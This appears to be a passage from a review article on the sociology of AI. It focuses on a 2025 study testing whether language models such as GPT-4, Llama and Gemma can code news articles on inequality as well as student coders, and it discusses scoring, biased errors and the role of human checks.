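Scientific AI covers research on AI as a field of science and a body of knowledge. A sociologist might study how rivalry for funding inside a laboratory affects which systems its members build. Technical AI covers research on particular technologies and their uses, such as driverless cars, automated weapons or software that decides who receives welfare. Cultural AI, the youngest category, covers research on AI as a social phenomenon shaped by culture. Than's example was Japan, where the way robots were presented to the public helped their development.

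Liu's categories are useful to a newcomer, but they overlap, and they work better for sorting sociologists' questions than for sorting technologies. Than placed Lei's study under technical AI because it concerns automation at work, but its most original finding, that companies valued robots for what they symbolised, belongs under cultural AI. Google's image labels could go under any of the three categories, depending on whether a sociologist studied the engineers who chose them, the women they describe or the public's belief that a machine has no prejudices.

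Than recommended the survey as a guide but objected to its coverage. Most of the research in it came from the Global North, almost none dealt with AI in poorer countries, and none compared countries. She thought sociologists should move away from a "Western-centric perspective". Her criticism applies to the field as much as to Liu, who could only survey what existed. Part of the gap may also be due to two of the three databases searched, Web of Science and Scopus, which index mainly English-language journals.

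The field has grown a great deal since then. In *A Sociological Eye on AI*, Solaroli and Garzonio (2026) reviewed the articles and special issues on generative AI that social scientists had published since 2024. They called this literature "vast, heterogeneous, and fragmented" and thought it still lacked a shared theoretical framework. Sociologists had also become less satisfied with studies of bias alone. Simon Lindgren, for example, warned of a "bias bias", the habit of treating sexism or racism in AI as a technical fault to repair when its causes lie in society.

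The largest change since Liu's survey is that researchers now use AI models to classify documents, analyse interviews or simulate survey respondents. His three categories don't cover this work because they all concern AI as something to study. Solaroli and Garzonio distinguished this sociology *with* AI from the sociology *of* AI.

It is harder to tell whether the geographical gap has closed. Solaroli and Garzonio cited a 2025 collection on global approaches to AI, which is a sign of interest, but in their conclusion they stressed the neglect of organisations and institutions and did not mention poorer countries. The gap clearly remains in research on automation and work. Wu and Sun wrote in 2025 that such research rests mainly on advanced economies, with a few exceptions, and Niño Zarazúa and Wang wrote much the same in 2026. Authors who study China have some interest in saying so, since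 it makes their work look more original. A count of the countries covered by sociological articles on AI in 2021 and in 2026 would be better evidence, especially if it included journals in Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese.

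## Data science work and the test of language models as research coders, to 2026

Little is public about Than's career since her doctorate. The Org, a business directory, lists her as a machine learning engineer at TikTok and a former senior data scientist at the insurer Prudential Financial. According to the entry, she works at TikTok on a knowledge graph for online shopping, a database of how products relate to each other, such as which cases fit which phone. The entry is undated and cites no source, so it is weak evidence of where she works now.

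She also continued her academic research. In May 2025, Sociological Methods & Research published *Updating "The Future of Coding"*, which Than wrote with Leanne Fan, Tina Law, Laura K. Nelson and Leslie McCall, a sociologist at the Graduate Center who studies inequality. They tested whether large language models, AI systems trained on text that can follow written instructions called prompts, could do qualitative coding as well as student research assistants. The five had presented an earlier version at a Yale workshop in 2024, according to McCall's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

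### The articles and their human coders

The test reused news articles that McCall had collected for *The Undeserving Rich* (2013), her book on American beliefs about inequality. She wanted to know whether and when the press had covered the rise in economic inequality that began in the late 1970s. Her team searched *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News & World Report* for economic keywords and took a random 10–15% of the results for each year from 1980 to 2012. More than half a dozen students then read the resulting 1,253 articles and sorted them into four categories. The examples here are invented:

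| Category | What the article discusses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economic inequality, openly or by implication | Executives' pay soars while factory wages stand still |
| 2 | Employment, without wages or income | Unemployment falls in Ohio |
| 3 | The income of one group, without comparison | Nurses win a pay rise |
| 4 | Irrelevant topics, such as inequality abroad | Rich and poor in Brazil |

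The students followed a 14-page guide because keywords could not identify the right articles. They coded one article as an implicit discussion of inequality, although it never used the words "rich" or "poor". It mentioned yachts and welfare in separate places, in a mildly mocking tone, and a reader had to know who owns yachts and who receives welfare to connect the two. Only about a quarter of the articles discussed inequality.

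Nelson, McCall and two others had already tried to automate this work in "The Future of Coding", which appeared online in 2018 and in print in 2021. They tested keyword lists, unsupervised methods and supervised machine learning. Unsupervised methods, such as the topic model in Than's Gab study, find their own groupings, while supervised methods learn from articles that people have already coded. Supervised learning came closest to the students' codes, but it requires programming skills and many hand-coded examples. A language model takes instructions in ordinary English, as a student does, and Than's team wanted to know whether it could use the students' guide.

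### Prompts, models and scores

The team tested one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4, and three that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. Newer models have superseded all four.

In every prompt, the team first told the model that it was a news classifier and named the general subject. They then gave it a definition, the full text of the article and a question, such as whether the article referred to American economic inequality. The model had to answer yes or no and justify its answer in a sentence. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero so that repeated runs would give much the same answers.

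The model first separated relevant articles (categories 1 to 3) from irrelevant ones. It then looked for inequality (category 1) among the 786 articles the students had coded as relevant. For each step, the team tried a prompt with no definition, one with a short definition written by the researchers, and one with a longer definition the model had drawn from the students' guide. For the second step, which was harder, they also tried adding two sample articles with their correct codes.

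They scored the answers by precision, recall and F1. An invented set of 200 articles shows how these work:

| | Humans: inequality | Humans: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: inequality | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Model: other | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, here 60 of 90, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model found, 60 of 80, or 0.75. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.71. F1 is low if either is low, so a model cannot get a good score by answering yes to everything. The same calculation for the "other" articles gives 0.78. Than and colleagues averaged the two F1 scores, weighted by the number of articles in each group, which gives 0.75.

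These are the weighted F1 scores that they reported:

| Task | Definition | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant? | None | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| | Researchers' | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| | Model's | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Is it about inequality? | None | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| | Researchers' | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| | Model's | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
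| The same, with two examples | None | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| | Researchers' | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On the first task, every model scored much higher than the 0.48 a program would get by calling all 1,253 articles relevant. None beat the supervised methods of the earlier study, though the best came close. GPT-4 usually led, but the best downloadable model was rarely more than 0.03 behind and scored slightly higher when the models wrote their own definitions. Gaps of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample of 786 articles.

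The two sample articles often made results worse, especially for Gemma 2. The team suspected that three full articles in one prompt were too much for the smaller models.

They were surprised that the models did almost as well without the definitions in the students' guide, which had taken years of work. The likely reason is that economic inequality is a familiar idea and the models were trained on a great deal of American news. A test on a more specialised subject had a different result. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, score interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, such as whether a teacher was clear about what whole a fraction referred to. They refined their instructions on 12 interviews and tested them on another 60. The model's scores matched the experts' 69% of the time with the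 first draft of the prompt and 76% with the refined version. When the model had to reason through the evidence before choosing a score, agreement rose to 80% with the refined prompt but fell to 63% with the draft. Careful definitions probably matter most when a researcher's concept differs from the everyday one.

### How good is 0.75?

Than and colleagues described their scores as comparable to acceptable agreement between human coders. This is too generous for the harder task, because researchers usually measure agreement between coders after allowing for chance, often with Cohen's kappa. In the invented example, the model and the humans agree on 75% of the articles. Two coders who assigned the same numbers of labels at random would agree on 51%. The model exceeded chance by 24 of a possible 49 percentage points, which gives a kappa of 0.49. Tang and colleagues required a kappa above 0.61,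 a conventional threshold for substantial agreement, before using a prompt in the main test. A weighted F1 of 0.75 probably falls short of that threshold, while GPT-4's 0.83 on the easier task would roughly meet it.

The choice of measure can greatly change how well a model appears to perform. On one of the mathematical themes, GPT-4.1's scores matched the experts' in 93% of interviews, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.20 because nearly all the interviews had the same score.

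The test's design also made the models look more accurate than they would be in practice. In the second step, they received only articles that students had already judged relevant. A researcher with a new collection would have to rely on the model for both steps, and each would miss some articles. If the first step kept 85% of the inequality articles and the second found 75% of those, she would end up with 64% of the total. Than's team also chose its prompt structure partly for its accuracy, then scored it on the whole collection. Unlike Tang and colleagues, the team held back no articles for a final test.

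The main result holds despite these problems. Models given about a page of instructions, and no training specific to the task, performed almost as well as software trained on hundreds of hand-coded articles.

### Where people stay in the process

Than and colleagues recommended a workflow in which researchers read some of the texts, write a coding guide and turn it into prompts. A language model then codes the collection, and the researchers check its answers by hand.

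The team urged academics to use downloadable models, which stay the same once downloaded. A company can change a closed model without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a study, and nobody outside the company can find out what data it was trained on.

They also advised running several prompts and models, because small changes in wording affected the answers, a sensitivity they called "unnerving". Taking the majority answer barely improved the best score, from 0.83 to 0.84, but it raised the worst from 0.59 to 0.75. The larger gain matters to a researcher who has no hand-coded articles to show her which prompt is bad. In their tests, three models or three prompts all agreed on 74% to 91% of the articles. A researcher could spot-check those and closely read the rest, roughly 110 to 330 articles in a collection of 1,253. Than and colleagues admitted that this might not save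 time overall, but thought it would direct the time to the articles that need it.

The spot checks are essential, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had pairs of AI coders work independently on four sets of material, from European human rights cases to medical abstracts, and then debate the items they had coded differently. Accuracy was higher where the debates were intense and unresolved, so quick agreement between models is a poor reason to skip the human reading. Kim and Mitchell also found that shorter codebooks gave better results, which fits the small benefit Than's team got from longer definitions.

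Than and colleagues conceded that supervised learning may still be better for a researcher who wants only the highest accuracy on a fixed set of categories. They also warned that their results would probably not carry over to material very different from English-language news. The magazine articles may have been in the models' training data, although the students' codes were not.

### When errors follow a pattern

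Mistakes concentrated in one group can create a false finding, while random mistakes make a finding less clear. Suppose a researcher interviews 1,000 refugees and 1,000 local residents, and 20% of each group mention religious hopes for their children. If a model codes all the residents correctly but wrongly adds the theme to 200 refugees, it is 90% accurate overall, but refugees appear twice as likely as residents to have such hopes.

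In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found errors of this kind in real interviews. Sociological Methods & Research published the study in the same month as Than's. The researchers used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews by hand. The researchers compared these codes with those from GPT-3.5, two versions of Llama 2, and small supervised models trained on the hand-coded interviews.

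The language models' errors on many of the 19 codes were related to characteristics of the person interviewed, such as refugee status, sex or education. This was true of only one code for the supervised models. Such errors could seriously distort a study's findings. The sociologists' coding showed that refugees were more likely than locals to express low educational ambitions for their children, and that the child's sex made no clear difference. When GPT-3.5's coding was used instead, the difference between refugees and locals disappeared, and parents seemed to have lower ambitions for sons.

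Average accuracy did not show any of this. GPT-3.5 was correct about 91% of the time, but its average F1 was only 0.41, because most codes were rare and it applied them too often. That F1 cannot be compared with the scores in Than's article, because Ashwin and colleagues measured only how well a model found each code and gave no credit for correctly leaving it off the many answers where it was absent.

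The models in the refugee study were older and weaker than those Than used, and they worked from machine translations into English of conversations about a community that was probably rare in their training data. American news magazines are much easier to code. But better models have not eliminated the problem. In Tang and colleagues' 2026 test, the interviews that GPT-4.1 coded correctly were slightly shorter on average than the others under all eight versions of the procedure. The difference was small and may be due to chance, but if experienced teachers talk for longer, it could bias a study comparing them with beginners.

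Than and colleagues reported averages for the whole period from 1980 to 2012, so the same question remains open for their own data. If magazines mostly hinted at inequality in the 1980s and discussed it openly later, and models miss hints more often, the models' codes would exaggerate the rise in coverage. The team could check this with data it already has by plotting the share of articles about inequality in each year, using the students' codes and then the model's, to see whether the two lines rise and fall together. This comparison would be more informative for McCall's original question than any F1 score.

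Ashwin and colleagues argued that a researcher who must code texts by hand anyway, to check for bias, might as well use those texts to train a small supervised model. Sample-size estimates support their argument. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that a model errs on 20% of refugees' answers but only 10% of locals', a researcher would need about 200 hand-coded answers from each group, which is already close to a usable training set. When Than's team trained Gemma 2 on their own articles, its accuracy peaked at around 600 articles and was no better than with prompts alone.

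The case for language models is stronger early in a project, when categories are still changing. A researcher who decides to put articles about executive pay in a separate category can rewrite a prompt in minutes, while a supervised model would need newly coded examples. Once the categories are settled, she could switch to a supervised model for the final count. Schwemmer's team advised researchers to test image-labelling services on the groups to be compared before relying on the results, and the same advice applies to both kinds of model.

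### Whether agreement is the right standard

All these tests treat the human codes as correct and measure how closely a machine can match them. Many qualitative researchers think this misses the purpose of coding. In *Scaling hermeneutics* (2025), a guide to coding with language models, Dunivin described coding as an interpretive practice that shapes the research question and refines the theory as well as labelling the text. If two of McCall's students had disagreed about the article on yachts, she might have realised that her guide did not explain how to treat mockery, and changed it. She would have missed this gap if a model had simply returned the right label.

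Than and colleagues thought that working with a model could lead to such discoveries. When prompts or models disagree, the researcher has a reason to re-examine her definition, as she would when students disagree. The models' one-sentence justifications can also point to something in the text. One model called an article on affirmative action relevant because it touched on the concentration of wealth, even though it was mainly about race. The guide asked for that distinction.

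These explanations deserve some caution because the models gave their answer before the reason. The written reason therefore cannot have produced the answer and may be only a plausible justification for it. Tang and colleagues put the reason first in their most successful prompts, which makes the reasoning part of the process but does not prove that the stated reasons decided the score.

The abstract of Than's article also goes further than its evidence in stating that using models this way "closely replicates traditional qualitative methods". The team evaluated labels but did not measure whether researchers who worked with a model understood their material as well as those who read all of it. It also ran most of its tests as a batch, with little back-and-forth between researcher and model.

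*Uses and Misuses of Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* separates tools that extend a researcher's analysis from tools that replace it, and argues that the discipline has no agreed way to decide whether model-assisted coding is an informal aid to thinking, a check on results or a source of confirmation bias. The risk of confirmation bias is more worrying given that definitions had little effect in Than's study. A model that codes inequality equally well with or without the researcher's definition may be applying the common idea of inequality. That did no harm in the study, because McCall's idea was close to the common one. But a scholar with an unusual concept might get conventional answers and take them as support. She could test for this by changing the definition, for example to count inequality between countries, and seeing whether the model's answers changed as they should.

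Nelson, Than's co-author, has since defended wider use of these models. In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer replied to scholars who want to exclude generative AI from reflexive research, in which researchers treat their own background and judgement as part of the analysis. They argued that the models differ widely, that many can be inspected and adjusted, and that they suit qualitative work because they process words in context and whole texts. This ability is useful for texts like the yacht article, which keyword methods would miss. But it does not fully answer the objection, because a model has no background of its own to reflect on, and researchers can reflect only on texts they have read.

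An experiment could make the dispute more concrete. Two teams of students would receive the same few hundred uncoded articles, and only one team would have a language model. Each would write a coding guide and a short account of its findings. Experienced researchers would then judge the results without knowing which team had used the model, and look for distinctions that one team drew and the other missed.
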